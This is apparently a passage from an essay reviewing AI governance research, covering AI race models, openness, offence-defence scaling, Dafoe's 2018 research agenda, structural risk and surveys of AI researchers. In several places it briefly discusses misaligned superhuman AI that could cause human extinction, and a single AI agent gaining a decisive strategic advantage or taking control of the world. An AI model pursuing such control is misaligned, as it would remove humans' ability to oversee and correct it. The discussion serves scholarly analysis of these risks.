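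Adding teams makes the race more dangerous when information is public or absent. When information is private, more teams can make the race safer if skill matters enough, as the last two rows show. In that case only weak teams take risks, and the strongest team is less likely to be weak when there are more teams.

Armstrong and colleagues suggest sharing technology, building trust between nations and encouraging groups to merge. Merging all groups into one project would come closest to Bostrom's original remedy. But reducing the number of teams from five to two already eliminates the risk in the first two rows of the no-information column, so partial consolidation may be very valuable.

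The percentages shouldn't be taken as forecasts. The paper doesn't estimate enmity or μ for any real developer, and it assumes the same enmity between every pair of teams. It also assumes that each unit of safety reduces performance by exactly one unit. If customers or regulators insisted on safe products, precautions might help a developer win, and much of the pressure to neglect safety would disappear. The teams also race only once and choose their safety only once, so no team can build a reputation or later punish a reckless rival.

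### Openness and the leader's margin

A developer's lead depends partly on how much it shares with its rivals. Bostrom (2017), in *Strategic Implications of Openness in AI Development*, asks what would happen if developers published their algorithms freely and released all their source code as soon as they could. OpenAI had recently launched with "open" in its name. The analysis is informal, and Bostrom calls its conclusions tentative.

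Bostrom thinks openness would probably speed up progress, because more people could use existing techniques at little cost and researchers would repeat less of each other's work. A law or norm that forced everyone to be open could slow it, though, because companies might invest less in research if they couldn't profit from keeping the results to themselves. Faster progress would bring the benefits of AI sooner, which matters to people alive today, almost 1% of whom die each year. It would also leave less time to work out how to control advanced AI. He gives both effects little weight because he expects a modest increase in openness to change the speed of progress only modestly.

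He is more worried that openness would shrink the leader's margin. If everyone had the same algorithms, developers would differ mainly in computing power and data, and more of them would be close to the front. Suppose some essential safety work takes six months and can begin only when the rest of an AI system is finished. A developer with a year's lead could stop to do the work, but one with a month's lead would have to give up first place to do it, and if there were many close rivals, at least one would probably go ahead without it. A narrow lead would also make it hard to use safety measures that reduce performance, such as one that made an AI run a hundred times slower.

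In the race model, openness reduces Δ, the leader's margin, but it might also reduce enmity. Developers who expect to share in the benefits of AI have less to lose if a rival builds it first, and Bostrom thinks a lasting commitment to openness could create goodwill for this reason. When information is public, safety depends on the ratio of Δ to enmity. If openness cut Δ from 0.3 to 0.1 and left enmity at 0.5, the leader's safety would fall from 0.6 to 0.2. If enmity also fell to 0.1, the leader's safety would be 1, or complete safety. Bostrom doesn't combine the two effects like this or estimate the size of either, so his concern about the margin is reasonable but doesn't settle whether openness makes a race more dangerous overall.

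A developer might try to get the benefits of both openness and secrecy by publishing now and becoming secretive when AI gets dangerous. Bostrom points out that if the developer can stop sharing whenever it likes, its present openness is not a credible promise to share later.

Openness would also make it harder for one developer to monopolize advanced AI, and preventing such a monopoly was one of the stated reasons for founding OpenAI. Its effect on governments and large companies depends on what limits progress. If the limit is computing power, which money can buy, openness should favour people and institutions that are already rich and powerful. If the limit is a missing idea, a small group might find it.

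Bostrom illustrates the second possibility with a simple model in which building an AI requires several key ideas. If a lone researcher has a 10% chance of finding any particular idea in time, ten researchers working together have about a 65% chance. The group is then about 6.5 times as likely as the individual to succeed if an AI needs only one idea, and about 276 times as likely if it needs three and each side has to find all of them for itself. Secrecy therefore favours large organisations. If everybody publishes, whoever adds the last idea can win, and a group's chances grow only roughly in proportion to its size.

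Bostrom treats monopoly and singletons as separate issues, so someone could oppose rule by a small group and still want a singleton to form. He thinks openness makes a singleton less likely, and says this might be catastrophic. His main reason, similar to the argument of his vulnerable world paper, is that some technology might make destruction much easier than protection. He also describes a developer that uses its lead to bring about global coordination, for instance by forming a singleton, and so permanently prevents the launch of more efficient but less desirable AI. He was still considering singletons four years after the race model.

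Bostrom doubts that many AI systems of similar strength would make a divided world safer by keeping one another in check, as some people hope. Open development might lead several labs to use the same design, with the same flaw in every copy. The systems might also compete with each other without helping humans. He compares this with early modern humans, whose rivalries did little for the other human species that lived alongside them.

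Bostrom supports openness about safety techniques and developers' goals. He is less sure that developers should be open about capabilities. That would help governments and the public prepare, but he cites the race model as a reason to think it could make competition more dangerous. In later models, this depends on how much luck there is in the race.

### Luck, waiting and safer technology

In *Racing to the Precipice*, the team with the highest score always wins. *Uncertainty, Information, and Risk in International Technology Races* (Emery-Xu, Park and Trager, 2023) models two states competing to build a powerful military technology, where a higher score makes a state more likely to win but does not guarantee it. Economists call this kind of rule a contest success function.

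The rule includes a number m, called decisiveness. A state whose score is ahead by d wins with probability 1/(1 + exp(−md)). With a lead of 0.5, the state wins about 62% of the time when m is 1 and about 99% when m is 10. When m is 0, each state has an even chance of winning, and as m grows without limit, the model approaches the rule in the 2013 paper.

In Emery-Xu and colleagues' model, states compete less if they learn that they are far apart in capability, but cut safety sharply to win if they learn that they are close. They find that public information about capability is less dangerous than private information unless the race is highly decisive. Armstrong and his co-authors had suggested, from their earlier model, that teams keep their knowledge private when enmity is high or skill matters a lot. When luck plays a larger part in the race, it may be safer for a government to tell rivals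 where they stand.

More decisive races are usually more dangerous in this model as well. If the loser's precautions also affect the chance of disaster, the race becomes more dangerous the more they matter compared with the winner's, because each state bears the burden of its own precautions while both benefit from them.

*Safety Not Guaranteed* (Stafford, Trager and Dafoe 2022), a preliminary draft, models two states that can wait, whereas the states above make only one decision. Each state knows how to build some version of a technology and has a fixed chance of learning more in every period. It can deploy the most powerful version it can build, deploy a weaker one that it understands better, or hold off and keep learning. A state that reaches the highest of three levels of knowledge can deploy without causing a disaster. As before, a disaster harms both states, and enmity determines how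 much a state minds losing.

In the model, making a technology safer can increase the total danger, an effect Stafford and colleagues call risk compensation. In a numerical example with enmity of 0.3 and one state starting ahead, both states immediately deploy the most powerful version if doing so carries less than about a 17% risk of disaster. If the risk is slightly higher, the state that is behind can hold back. An improvement that took the risk from just above 17% to just below it would therefore make disaster more likely over the whole race. This happens only around such thresholds. Once the technology is safe enough that both states will deploy it anyway, further safety improvements can only reduce the danger.

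In this model, a close race can also be safer than an unequal one, whereas in the 2013 model with public information, a bigger lead always allows more safety. A state that is behind may gamble on technology it barely understands if it badly wants to avoid losing and the technology has a decent chance of working. If it caught up, it could get the same performance with less risk. When enmity is moderate, or the weaker state has little chance of winning even if it cuts corners, that state waits, and the danger grows as it catches up.

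So an outside country can't assume that helping either the leading state or the one behind will make the race safer. Stafford and colleagues suggest that it might do better to reduce enmity, for example by creating institutions that build trust. Enmity is the only factor in their model that always works in the same direction, since lowering it either reduces the danger or leaves it unchanged. Lowering enmity never increases the danger in the 2013 model either.

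*The IAEA Solution* (Stafford and Trager, 2022) models a pact in which the state that is behind in a race gives up one dangerous kind of technology and the leader shares other discoveries with it. The title refers to the International Atomic Energy Agency, which helps countries use nuclear energy for peaceful purposes and checks that they don't divert it to weapons. The modelled pact is self-enforcing, meaning that each side does better by keeping it than by breaking it. It can sometimes, but not always, reduce the risk. This directly challenges the idea that a world without a singleton can't solve such problems.

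All these results rest on assumed payoffs. Stafford and colleagues also concentrate on the least dangerous equilibrium when their model has more than one, so real states that failed to coordinate on it could do worse. One counterexample from such a model is enough to refute a general rule, such as the rule that safer technology always means a safer race. But a government can't use the model to work out which side of the 17% threshold it is on, or whether a real race has such a threshold.

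### When more weapons favour the defender

Besides races, the case for a singleton includes Bostrom's worry, in the openness paper, that attackers might gain a lasting advantage over defenders. Scholars of international security call the relative ease of attack and defence the offence-defence balance, and they have mostly treated it as a fixed feature of a period's technology. One common definition puts the balance at 3 to 1 if an attacker needs $3 million of forces to beat a defender with $1 million of forces.

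Garfinkel and Dafoe (2019), who were both at FHI, point out in *How does the offense-defense balance scale?* that this definition assumes $6 million would be just enough to beat $2 million. They show that this can be false by using contest success functions, which relate each side's investment to how well an attack goes, and increasing both investments together.

One of their models concerns zero days, which are software flaws that the software's developers and users don't know about. Attackers and defenders both search for these flaws, either to exploit them or to fix them. In the model, extra effort by both sides helps the attacker at first and the defender later. Suppose a program has ten flaws, each unit of effort finds one of them, and the two sides' discoveries are unrelated. If each side puts in one unit, the attacker can expect to hold 0.9 flaws that the defender has missed. This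 rises to 2.5 at five units each, then falls back to 0.9 at nine and to zero at ten, when the defender has found every flaw.

A ground invasion can follow the same pattern. An attacker can choose where to strike, while the defender has to spread its troops along the whole border. But only so many troops can usefully fight in one place. Garfinkel and Dafoe give an example with ten possible points of attack, where breaking through takes twice as many troops as the defender has at that point. One unit is the most troops that can usefully fight at a single point. With one unit on each side, the attacker gets 0.8 units through the line. With two on each side, it gets 1.2 through. With five, it gets none through, because the defender has half a unit at each point and the attacker can't bring more than one unit to any of them.

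The pattern appears when four conditions hold together:

- A fully defended point is almost impossible to break through.
- With enough investment, the defender can fully defend every point.
- At lower levels of investment, the attacker can find and use gaps.
- The attack as a whole succeeds only if the attacker breaks through somewhere.

Missile defence probably fails the second condition. Suppose a ship fires one interceptor at each incoming missile, and interceptors work 90% of the time. If an enemy fires ten missiles, about one gets through, and if it fires a hundred, about ten do. The ship can't make up for this by firing many more interceptors, because they would get in each other's way. Increasing missiles and interceptors together therefore keeps helping the attacker. The homemade nuclear bomb in Bostrom's vulnerable world paper looks even harder to defend against, since no amount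 of spending would let a government guard every place where someone might set one off.

AI could make these effects more important because it can quickly and cheaply increase the number of flaws each side finds or drones each side controls. Garfinkel and Dafoe think the short-term result for software is unclear. Better tools could help attackers if both sides are still finding only a small share of the flaws. But if both sides use similar tools, they may find many of the same flaws, which would help defenders. In the long run, defenders would have a decisive advantage if they could find most of the flaws in their systems faster than programmers added new ones.

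The existing evidence on software was thin. The security researcher Eric Rescorla had argued in 2005 that attackers rarely rediscover the flaws that defenders find, which would mean that searching for flaws does little to help defenders. A 2017 RAND study gave this some support but didn't settle it. Garfinkel and Dafoe's model is consistent with Rescorla's argument at low levels of effort but predicts that the argument will fail if effort grows enough, though the model can't be used to estimate how much is enough. The pattern held when they relaxed several of their assumptions, but each model covers only a single round of conflict, with no later waves of attackers or reinforcements. Their historical examples, such as the Normandy landings of 1944, illustrate the mechanism but don't test it.

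They also don't claim that stronger defence would bring peace, because scholars disagree about how the balance between attack and defence affects war. *The Offense-Defense Balance and The Costs of Anarchy*, a paper on GovAI's website, models two states that choose how heavily to arm and whether to attack. The states do best when defence has a large advantage, because they can deter attacks cheaply, and worst when attack has a moderate advantage, because deterrence is expensive and any wars are large. When attack has a very large advantage, war is likely but tends to be shorter and less costly. A shift towards attack could therefore leave states worse off or better off, depending on the initial balance.

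## The 2018 research agenda and its three groups of questions

Each of the race models isolates a few variables and leaves out everything else that might decide how a real contest over AI goes. In *AI Governance: A Research Agenda*, Dafoe tried to list the questions researchers would have to answer about those missing factors. The first draft dates from July 2017 and the 53-page version 1.0 from August 2018. Dafoe wrote most of it, and colleagues contributed substantially to several parts. The agenda refers to existing work on the questions but contains no new findings.

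Dafoe asks readers to imagine that, a year from now, a leading AI laboratory thinks a breakthrough is close. It concludes that a big push would probably give it superhuman abilities in strategically important fields within 6 to 24 months. These fields might include hacking, persuasion, intelligence analysis or AI research. The lab doesn't know which abilities would come first, how they would combine or how hard it would be to make them safe. Dafoe's "AI governance problem" is to prepare for this scenario and for the other high-stakes effects of advanced AI.

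The agenda deals with risks more than opportunities. In the preface, Dafoe says this is partly because risks are often more urgent to anticipate and markets are less likely to deal with them. The agenda concentrates on extreme risks because he was writing for people who give priority to extreme stakes. Many of them belonged to effective altruism, a movement that tries to work out how to do the most good. Dafoe gave a further reason in a 2017 talk to that movement in Boston. As an aid to thinking, he calculated that if a billion people lived on Earth for a billion years, each for about a century, there would be about 10,000 trillion lives, so even a tiny reduction in the probability of extinction would be very valuable. Cremer and Kemp later said most people don't share this kind of longtermist premise. But most of the agenda doesn't depend on it, since someone who cares only about the next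 fifty years still has reason to avoid a world war.

The agenda's main subject is transformative AI, which Dafoe defines as advanced AI that could lead to radical changes in welfare, wealth or power. Other writers had reserved the term for AI that would cause changes as large as the agricultural or industrial revolution. Dafoe chose a lower threshold because the first domesticated plants and steam engines wouldn't have looked revolutionary to most people. He admits this broad definition could distract researchers from the biggest effects. The definition is also less closely tied to the idea of a singleton. Superintelligence controlled by one developer is an obvious route to world domination, but AI can be transformative in Dafoe's sense even when many firms and states have it.

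### Four sources of catastrophe

Dafoe's list of catastrophic risks starts with robust totalitarianism. AI could help leaders detect lies, manipulate people and track them through sensors and digital records, which would shift power away from the public. Dictators have historically needed officers and soldiers willing to carry out repression, but might not need them if they had autonomous weapons.

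He also fears a war between great powers, possibly a nuclear one. A state that expected a rival to gain a powerful new weapon might attack before the rival had it. Or automated systems might escalate a crisis too quickly for people to control and start a war that neither side wanted.

Another danger is superhuman AI that isn't fully aligned with human values, which could lead to human extinction. Dafoe thinks this is much more likely in a race, because safety measures plausibly take time. In his 2017 talk, he described a conjecture, based on a comparison with new drugs, that aligning an AI might not be very hard if developers could test the final system for long enough before releasing it, but might be almost impossible if they couldn't.

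Even a world that escaped these disasters could suffer what he calls value erosion from competition. Each actor must repeatedly choose between pursuing what it ultimately values and adapting to the competition to gain power and wealth. The hobbyists in Bostrom's 2002 paper faced the same problem. In a later essay, Dafoe credits Bostrom's work on human evolution with discussing the idea, and suggests that global economic competition may already be eroding privacy and relative equality.

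The 2018 agenda retains much of the 2005 note. Its list includes arms races and evolutionary pressure, and a later section covers inequality, but the race to colonize space is gone. The biggest change is that tyranny, which Bostrom had warned was a risk of his remedy, is now the first danger the remedy must address.

Dafoe treats all these risks as externalities, meaning harms to people other than those responsible for them. These harms may also cross borders and generations. He thinks building the right institutions, including norms and political arrangements, is plausibly close to both necessary and sufficient for dealing with the risks. This view keeps Bostrom's diagnosis and leaves open how many decision-makers there should be at the top. The claim about institutions is strong, and it seems weakest for misaligned AI. If nobody knew how to build a safe superhuman system, good institutions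 could stop people from building an unsafe one, but they couldn't supply the missing knowledge.

### The technical landscape

Dafoe divides the field into three clusters of questions, which he calls the technical landscape, AI politics and AI ideal governance, and compares them to the work of planning a new city. The technical landscape is like knowing the strength and price of steel. AI politics is like understanding what developers, residents and businesses want and how they might harm one another. AI ideal governance is like drawing up a plan for the best city they could build together.

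One technical question is how sudden the arrival of powerful AI might be. Suppose progress depends on three inputs, such as computing power, data and ideas, and the scarcest one limits it. Dafoe writes this in a footnote as f(X, Y, Z) = MIN(X, Y, Z). If X is 0 while Y and Z are both 1, progress is 0, and raising X alone to 1 raises progress to 1. Similarly, one new algorithm could put a large stock of existing computers to use and suddenly improve many abilities at once, which could leave one developer far ahead of the rest. Dafoe cites Bostrom among those who have argued that rapid general progress is possible and Robin Hanson among the sceptics, but doesn't take a side.

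Dafoe also asks what strategic properties new kinds of AI would have, such as whether they would favour attack or defence. He thinks technology that favours defence generally makes a world of several powers more stable, so the answer affects whether such a world could last. A technology can also be what he calls destruction-biased, meaning it makes things of value easy to destroy but perhaps hard to capture.

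The cost of safety may matter even more. Dafoe describes several views:

- Safety is easy, and costs perhaps 1% to 10% of what it costs to develop the system.
- It is of medium difficulty, and costs 10% to 100%.
- It is hard or nearly impossible, and costs more than the system itself.

People who agree on medium difficulty can still disagree about what would happen. Companies might take enough care because they don't want accidents, or might learn to after a few accidents lead to lawsuits and regulation. Humanity might muddle through, as it has with nuclear weapons. Or the pursuit of profit and power, together with overconfidence, might defeat every safety effort. Dafoe thinks this last outcome is most likely if reckless development produces no recoverable accidents to warn people.

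If AI can be made safe with little sacrifice and a small lead brings little advantage, Dafoe expects the problem to be manageable without radical new institutions. If safety requires a large sacrifice and a lead brings a large advantage, the world may need more extreme solutions. The need for anything like a singleton therefore depends partly on an engineering question that nobody had answered, but that people who disagree about global control could in principle investigate. Bostrom's note didn't make this dependence explicit.

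Forecasting also belongs to this cluster. Suppose E is an important event, such as AI becoming able to replace a large group of workers, and Y is a measurable target that should signal it. Dafoe wants both P(Y | E) and P(not Y | not E) to be close to 1, so that researchers see the signal when the event happens and don't see it otherwise. He also wants forecasters to include some targets that might well be reached soon. If every target has less than a 1% chance of being reached soon, people will learn little when none is.

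### AI politics

The political questions start with domestic politics. Dafoe asks, for example, whether AI and sensors will make surveillance so cheap and effective that they strengthen authoritarian governments. But surveillance could also help states verify agreements and support what he calls "stabilization", the prevention of world-destroying technology. He asks whether people could get that protection without giving up privacy. Some forms of encryption let a computer analyse data without decrypting it, so a government might search for evidence of a crime without reading everyone's messages. This would reduce the loss of privacy under Bostrom's High-tech Panopticon, but it wouldn't settle who decides what counts as a crime.

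Another question is how public opinion might change policy. When the Soviet Union launched the Sputnik satellite in 1957, American intelligence agencies already knew about Soviet progress, and the Eisenhower administration tried and failed to persuade the public that the launch wasn't very significant. Within months the United States had reoriented its technology policy and set up a new military research agency. A similar shock could start an AI race that leaders didn't want. Dafoe suggests anticipating such reactions with surveys based on possible scenarios.

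At the international level, Dafoe asks whether a few companies will capture most of the value from AI, and whether countries without such companies will spend heavily on national champions. He also asks when a government might start to treat AI research as a matter of national security and close it off. He thinks competitors in an AI race may be tempted to give up transparency or democracy as well as safety.

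Dafoe calls it plausible and important that a race is more dangerous when the leader's margin is small, but asks whether this conclusion is robust. He cites a 2004 model in which a technology race is most intense when the competitors are far apart. Stafford, Trager and Dafoe later built a model in which a close race is sometimes safer. The answer affects policy because Dafoe argues elsewhere in the agenda that if close races are more dangerous, AI leaders should arguably keep their capabilities from spreading.

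### Avoiding or ending a race

States that want to avoid a race can use norms, non-binding agreements, treaties or institutions. Norms can develop without anyone formally accepting them, but they tend to be crude. Treaties can specify what each party must do, so they are more effective but harder to negotiate. An institution such as the World Trade Organization adds a permanent staff that can settle unclear cases and check compliance. Dafoe observes that international cooperation often begins with norms, then moves to weak treaties between a few states, and ends with institutions. This resembles the long trend towards larger organizations that Bostrom described, but these institutions have limited tasks and no general supremacy.

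Dafoe then conjectures that six conditions make cooperation on transformative AI more likely, and compares AI with other fields on each:

| Condition | Dafoe's assessment of AI in 2018 |
|---|---|
| All parties see a strong interest in reaching agreement | Could be favourable, if they come to see unrestricted racing as an existential risk |
| They trust each other in other matters | Favourable, because China and the West had a relatively cooperative relationship compared with other arms races |
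| They agree on what compliance means | Unfavourable |
| They can check compliance easily, publicly and quickly | Unfavourable, though new techniques might help |
| A party risks little if another one cheats | Unfavourable, though new techniques might help |
| Nobody has much to gain from cheating | Unfavourable |

The risk from cheating is lower if breakout time, the time a cheat would need to gain a dangerous capability, is long enough for the others to respond. It is also lower if defence has the advantage, or if everyone can predict that the next generation of AI won't be transformative.

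Dafoe doesn't explain each unfavourable score, but other parts of the agenda suggest some reasons. Military and civilian AI may be hard to tell apart, which would make inspection difficult. The agenda also suggests some ways to improve the scores, though in 2018 these were still research topics. Cheap surveillance combined with encryption might let inspectors check compliance without learning a country's secrets. If engineers could separate a system's goals from its abilities, inspectors might examine the goals alone. States might even write heavy penalties into contracts that an AI would enforce, since great powers have no strong court above them to enforce agreements.

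Dafoe gives the six conditions no weights, and a strong score on one might make up for a weak score on another, so four unfavourable scores don't amount to a forecast. Governments that believed a race could kill everyone might accept inspections that they would refuse in an ordinary trade dispute. This depends on what leaders believe, since a real danger that they don't believe in does nothing to satisfy the first condition.

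The assessment of China and the West was open to doubt even at the time. Elsewhere in the agenda, Dafoe reports worries in the United States and Europe that China was unfairly using its market power to extract technical knowledge from Western firms, which he thinks were arguably the reason for the Trump administration's trade war. His 2020 essay mentions trade and investment controls motivated by national security, and competition policy that both shapes and responds to great-power rivalry, though it doesn't name China. Trust between governments can disappear in a few years, so this assessment was likely to go out of date sooner than the others. Without it, his case that AI might be unusually open to cooperation rests on a shared fear of disaster and on verification methods that might or might not be possible.

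Dafoe also considers handing some of the work to a third party and describes four models. The weakest is an international agency that sets safety standards. He thinks this is almost certainly feasible and worth pursuing, and it would directly address the problem of agreeing on what compliance means. A stronger body, like the WTO or the International Atomic Energy Agency, would also check whether states were complying, rule on violations, and authorize other states to impose sanctions. A violator with powerful allies might still escape punishment, because enforcement would be left to states.

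In the third model, the institution has enough power of its own to enforce cooperation. In the fourth, called the "Atomic Development Authority", the institution would develop AI itself, hold a monopoly on the technology, and be sufficiently outside the control of the great powers. The name recalls the proposals for international control of nuclear technology that failed with the Baruch Plan.

Neither of the two weaker bodies would come close to being a singleton. An enforcer that could overrule every great power on AI would be supreme in that field, but could leave taxes, borders and most other matters to states. The monopoly is harder to classify, because if AI became the main source of military and economic power, a monopoly that controlled it might be able to control everything else too, whatever its charter said. Dafoe says that such institutions, especially the monopoly, would need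 very careful design to reassure powerful actors and ensure that competent, well-motivated people ran them. He also asks whether great powers would ever give up enough power to create them, but doesn't try to answer.

### What remained of the singleton

The word "singleton" doesn't occur in the agenda, but "decisive strategic advantage" occurs twice. The first is in a reading list, as the title of a chapter in Bostrom's *Superintelligence*. The other is in the discussion of strategic properties, where Dafoe takes his definition from the same book. He treats such an advantage as an extreme case that would be more likely if attackers or first movers were favored.

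Ideas from singleton theory still appear in the agenda under other names. After discussing models of a third-party body, Dafoe asks whether one side in a race could form a winning coalition, or whether one or several racers could carry out unilateral "stabilization" of the world without risking catastrophe. He then says that the part on ideal governance discusses the desirable properties of "a candidate world hegemon". A hegemon is a dominant state or other actor, so a world hegemon would be a singleton or something very close to it. But the word "hegemon" doesn't appear again in that part, which discusses what people might want from global institutions in general.

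In that part, Dafoe asks what people would build if they could cooperate well enough, so he takes for granted the cooperation that Bostrom's 2005 note treats as the main difficulty. He recommends the policy aims he had drawn up with Bostrom and Flynn, but leaves the two about digital minds off his list. He then identifies a tension between the principles of security, which includes AI safety and conditional stabilization, and autonomy, which includes freedom, continuity and national sovereignty.

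Dafoe accepts much of Bostrom's argument about security. Preventing new extreme risks may require centralized control over AI development, or extensive surveillance of AI projects and the ability to shut them down readily. Several cooperating powers might achieve the same safety, but he thinks safety may require concentrating power and authority. He then asks which arrangement would stabilize the world with the least infringement on autonomy. Answering this requires comparing a singleton with weaker institutions, which Bostrom didn't do in his note and Dafoe doesn't do either.

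Dafoe says more than Bostrom about how to keep a powerful institution from being abused. A totalitarian group could take control of it, or a majority could use it to oppress everyone else. Countries have guarded against both dangers with elections, independent courts, protected rights, divided powers and federalism. Dafoe wants researchers to learn from political scientists who study these safeguards instead of working out good government from scratch. Bostrom's warning about a bad singleton still applies, because it is unclear whether the safeguards would work in an institution with no outside rival.

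In the slides *AI Strategy, Policy, and Governance*, Dafoe (2019) describes good governance as usually effective, legitimate, inclusive and adaptive. This is a stricter test than Bostrom's definition of a singleton, which a world dictatorship can meet. A hegemon that took over by force might be effective, but would be hard to call legitimate or inclusive.

Dafoe calls ideal governance the least developed cluster, both in the agenda and among people working on AI governance. It fills four pages, compared with 19 for the technical landscape and 14 for AI politics. The agenda is therefore reasonable evidence of what its contributors had thought through by 2018. It is weaker evidence of what they considered most important, because Dafoe deliberately avoids saying what researchers should work on first and tells them to follow their own skills and interests.

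An agenda also can't show what a field did afterwards. Researchers may ignore a question that fills several pages and spend years on one from a footnote. Even if later publications closely matched the agenda, that wouldn't prove it had guided them, since some of the work was already under way. Dafoe cites a draft of his own paper with Garfinkel on attack and defence, a 2017 survey of AI researchers and an FHI report on China from March 2018, so the agenda describes an existing programme as well as proposing a new one.

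### Superintelligence, ecology and ordinary technology

In his September 2020 essay *AI Governance: Opportunity and Theory of Impact*, Dafoe urges people concerned about the long-term future to also prepare for more conventional kinds of AI development. Many of them came to the subject through what he calls the superintelligence perspective, which imagines an AI agent vastly more capable than any human. Such an agent would be enough to threaten human existence, but he argues that AI could do so without one. He finds the superintelligence perspective most useful for scenarios with very fast progress.

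The AI ecology perspective replaces the single agent with a large and varied population of AI systems. Some would act like agents, and others would be more like services or corporations. Drexler (2019) gives one version in *Reframing Superintelligence*, an FHI technical report. In his example, a superb translation system might need deep knowledge of history, chemistry and psychology, but its task is only to turn one text into another, which doesn't require a plan to change the world.

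Drexler argues that people could get the benefits of general intelligence from many such services, including one that develops new services. If AI can gradually automate every human task, it can also automate AI research. AI technology could then improve very quickly across many organisations, without any single machine having to rewrite itself. People could still build a superintelligent agent, but they would have less reason to, and by then the rest of the world would have superintelligent services of its own.

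This weakens one argument for expecting a singleton. In *Superintelligence*, Bostrom lists "superpowers", such as hacking and strategic planning, which an agent has only if it far exceeds the rest of the world combined. Drexler distinguishes these from "supercapabilities", which are enormous only by present standards, so many actors can have the same supercapability without any of them having the superpower. He also sees serious problems with letting a well-meaning AI agent take control of the world. People wouldn't agree on what human values are or trust a machine to optimize the world for them, and powerful actors would probably strike first to stop it.

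Drexler's alternative is to prepare strong defences before dangerous agents exist. AI systems would design attacks and defences in simulated contests. The simulated conditions could give attackers qualitative advantages, while the defenders had an overwhelming quantitative advantage. Security services would then monitor the physical capabilities of untrustworthy actors and restrain those actors where necessary. Drexler says this wouldn't require aligning a superintelligent agent. But services that could restrain anybody anywhere would have much of the supremacy that defines a singleton. He wants them to be impartial, and says his brief analysis raises more questions about the political order behind them than it can explore. He also acknowledges that rapid progress with secret tools could open wide gaps between competitors and concentrate ability in the leader. So his argument makes a single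 dominant machine look less likely, but gives much less reason to think that power would stay divided.

The third view in Dafoe's essay is that AI is a general-purpose technology, like steam power, electricity or computers. He considers this view the closest to that of most economists and policy analysts. Even ordinary AI could make surveillance and repression cheaper, reduce workers' share of income or undermine nuclear stability. In *How will we govern super-powerful AI?*, on the website Big Think, Dafoe says the issue is that AI will very likely be powerful and generate wealth, not whether it will want to dominate the world. In a later handbook chapter, Dafoe (2022) still describes AI as a general-purpose technology and expects its effects to be broad, deep and hard to foresee.

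These views are compatible, but they lead to different priorities. The more strongly someone expects a machine to gain a decisive strategic advantage soon, the more reason they have to concentrate on the few groups most likely to build it. Under the other two views, the danger is spread across many more scenarios, and existing governments, companies and courts matter more. Dafoe doesn't know which view will prove most useful, so he recommends a mixed portfolio. He wants the field to be a "Metropolis" with close connections to computer science, social science and policymaking, rather than an isolated "Island".

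Dafoe keeps the older questions. A developer that built superintelligence would have to decide who controlled the system and how to share the benefits, which Dafoe calls the problem of constitution design. In his 2017 talk, he had said that the heads of leading AI companies were already asking what voting rule they should use to control a superintelligence. Dafoe had made this one problem among many, but someone who worked on it in 2020 would still have been studying how to govern something like a singleton.

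### Structural risk

Taking a broader view of AI also requires a broader account of how it causes harm. Many analysts divide the risks into accidents, in which a system behaves in unintended ways, and misuse, in which someone uses it maliciously. According to *Clarifications about structural risk from AI*, a later forum post, this division misses a great deal. The post draws on *Thinking About Risks From AI* (Zwetsloot and Dafoe, 2019), an article on the website Lawfare that added a third category, structural risk. Remco Zwetsloot had compiled a reading list on AI and international security for FHI.

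Structural risks come from how a technology changes people's incentives and choices. A new technology might force developers to choose between safety and performance, or make a competition seem winner-take-all. GovAI's *Thinking About Risks From AI*, a summary of the article, gives nuclear deterrence and cyber conflict as areas where AI could be destabilizing without fitting into either of the usual categories. Dafoe had already described something similar in the 2018 agenda as "AI systemic risks". His example was an unplanned nuclear war that became more likely, without any accident or misuse of AI, because AI had changed the military situation before states could develop norms and institutions to match.

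In the 2020 essay, Dafoe illustrates the idea with the combustion engine, which contributed to urban sprawl, strategic bombing and climate change. It is hard to blame any one person or company for these effects, or to find a moment just before the harm when one better decision would have prevented it.

AI could shift power between states in a similarly diffuse way. A state that expects to fall behind may not trust its rival's promise to behave well once the rival is stronger, and may decide to fight while it still can. This could happen without malice on either side or a malfunctioning machine. Dafoe also worries that social media has made it harder for citizens of democracies to work from agreed facts, which could leave their governments less able to manage advanced AI. He compares such indirect causes to smoking, because a policy that reduces smoking can prevent more cancer deaths than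 investment in chemotherapy does.

The categories overlap. If a company racing its competitors skips a safety test and its system then fails, the failure is an accident with a structural cause. Almost any disaster has some structural causes if traced back far enough, so calling it structural isn't enough to identify what should change. The label is most useful as a reminder to examine incentives as well as the last person who could have prevented the harm.

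Global coordination problems are structural risks because the danger comes from the incentives of separate actors. But structural risk is a broader category, and a singleton might not prevent all of it. A world government in 1900 would probably have welcomed the motor car, and even with perfect coordination between countries, it could have failed to foresee suburbs, bombers or a warmer climate. It would later have found it easier to limit emissions than separate states do. This supports Bostrom's concern with coordination, but foresight and the ability to adapt also matter.

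### What the research was supposed to produce

Dafoe regards the international control of AI as one of the most important problems in the field, but in the 2020 essay he predicts that any attempt to draft a blueprint many years ahead is almost guaranteed to fail. Too much will depend on details of technology, diplomacy and personality that nobody can know in advance. He still thinks people should try, because those who have worked through possible plans will be better prepared when a real negotiation begins. On this view, the four models of a third-party body in the 2018 agenda were more exercises than proposals.

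Dafoe applies the same thinking to research in general. In the "product model", the value of research lies in its written answers to specific questions. He prefers a "field-building model", in which the value also includes the expertise, connections, trained people and credibility that researchers gain. He estimates that perhaps 80% of the value of AI governance research comes from these other assets. For technical AI safety, he thinks the written product accounts for a larger share, but still less than half.

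Dafoe gives no calculation for the 80%, and he directed a research centre that would benefit if funders believed it. The figure also makes the programme hard to judge from its publications, because the content of the papers would account for only a fifth of their purpose. Testing the figure would require evidence about who joined the field, where they went to work, and whether anyone with power asked for their advice.

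## Surveys of AI researchers and the public

Any scheme for governing AI, from a singleton to a modest treaty, needs some people to build it and many others to accept it. Researchers can partly test whether an authority would meet Dafoe's standard of legitimacy by asking people about it. His 2018 agenda also called for better forecasts and for work on public opinion. FHI researchers and their colleagues ran three surveys relevant to these questions, two of AI researchers in 2016 and 2019 and one of American adults in 2018.

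### When machines might outperform people

*When Will AI Exceed Human Performance?* (Grace, Salvatier and colleagues, 2017) is based on a survey of researchers who had published in 2015 at NIPS or ICML, two leading machine learning conferences. Of the 1,634 researchers contacted, 352 (21%) responded between 3 May and 28 June 2016. Katja Grace worked at both FHI and AI Impacts, a research group that studies the future of AI. Her co-authors included Dafoe.

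Their main question was about "high-level machine intelligence" (HLMI), which exists when "unaided machines can accomplish every task better and more cheaply than human workers". They adapted the idea from an earlier FHI survey, Müller and Bostrom's *Future progress in artificial intelligence* (2025; first in print 2016), which required only a machine that could do most human professions at least as well as a typical person.

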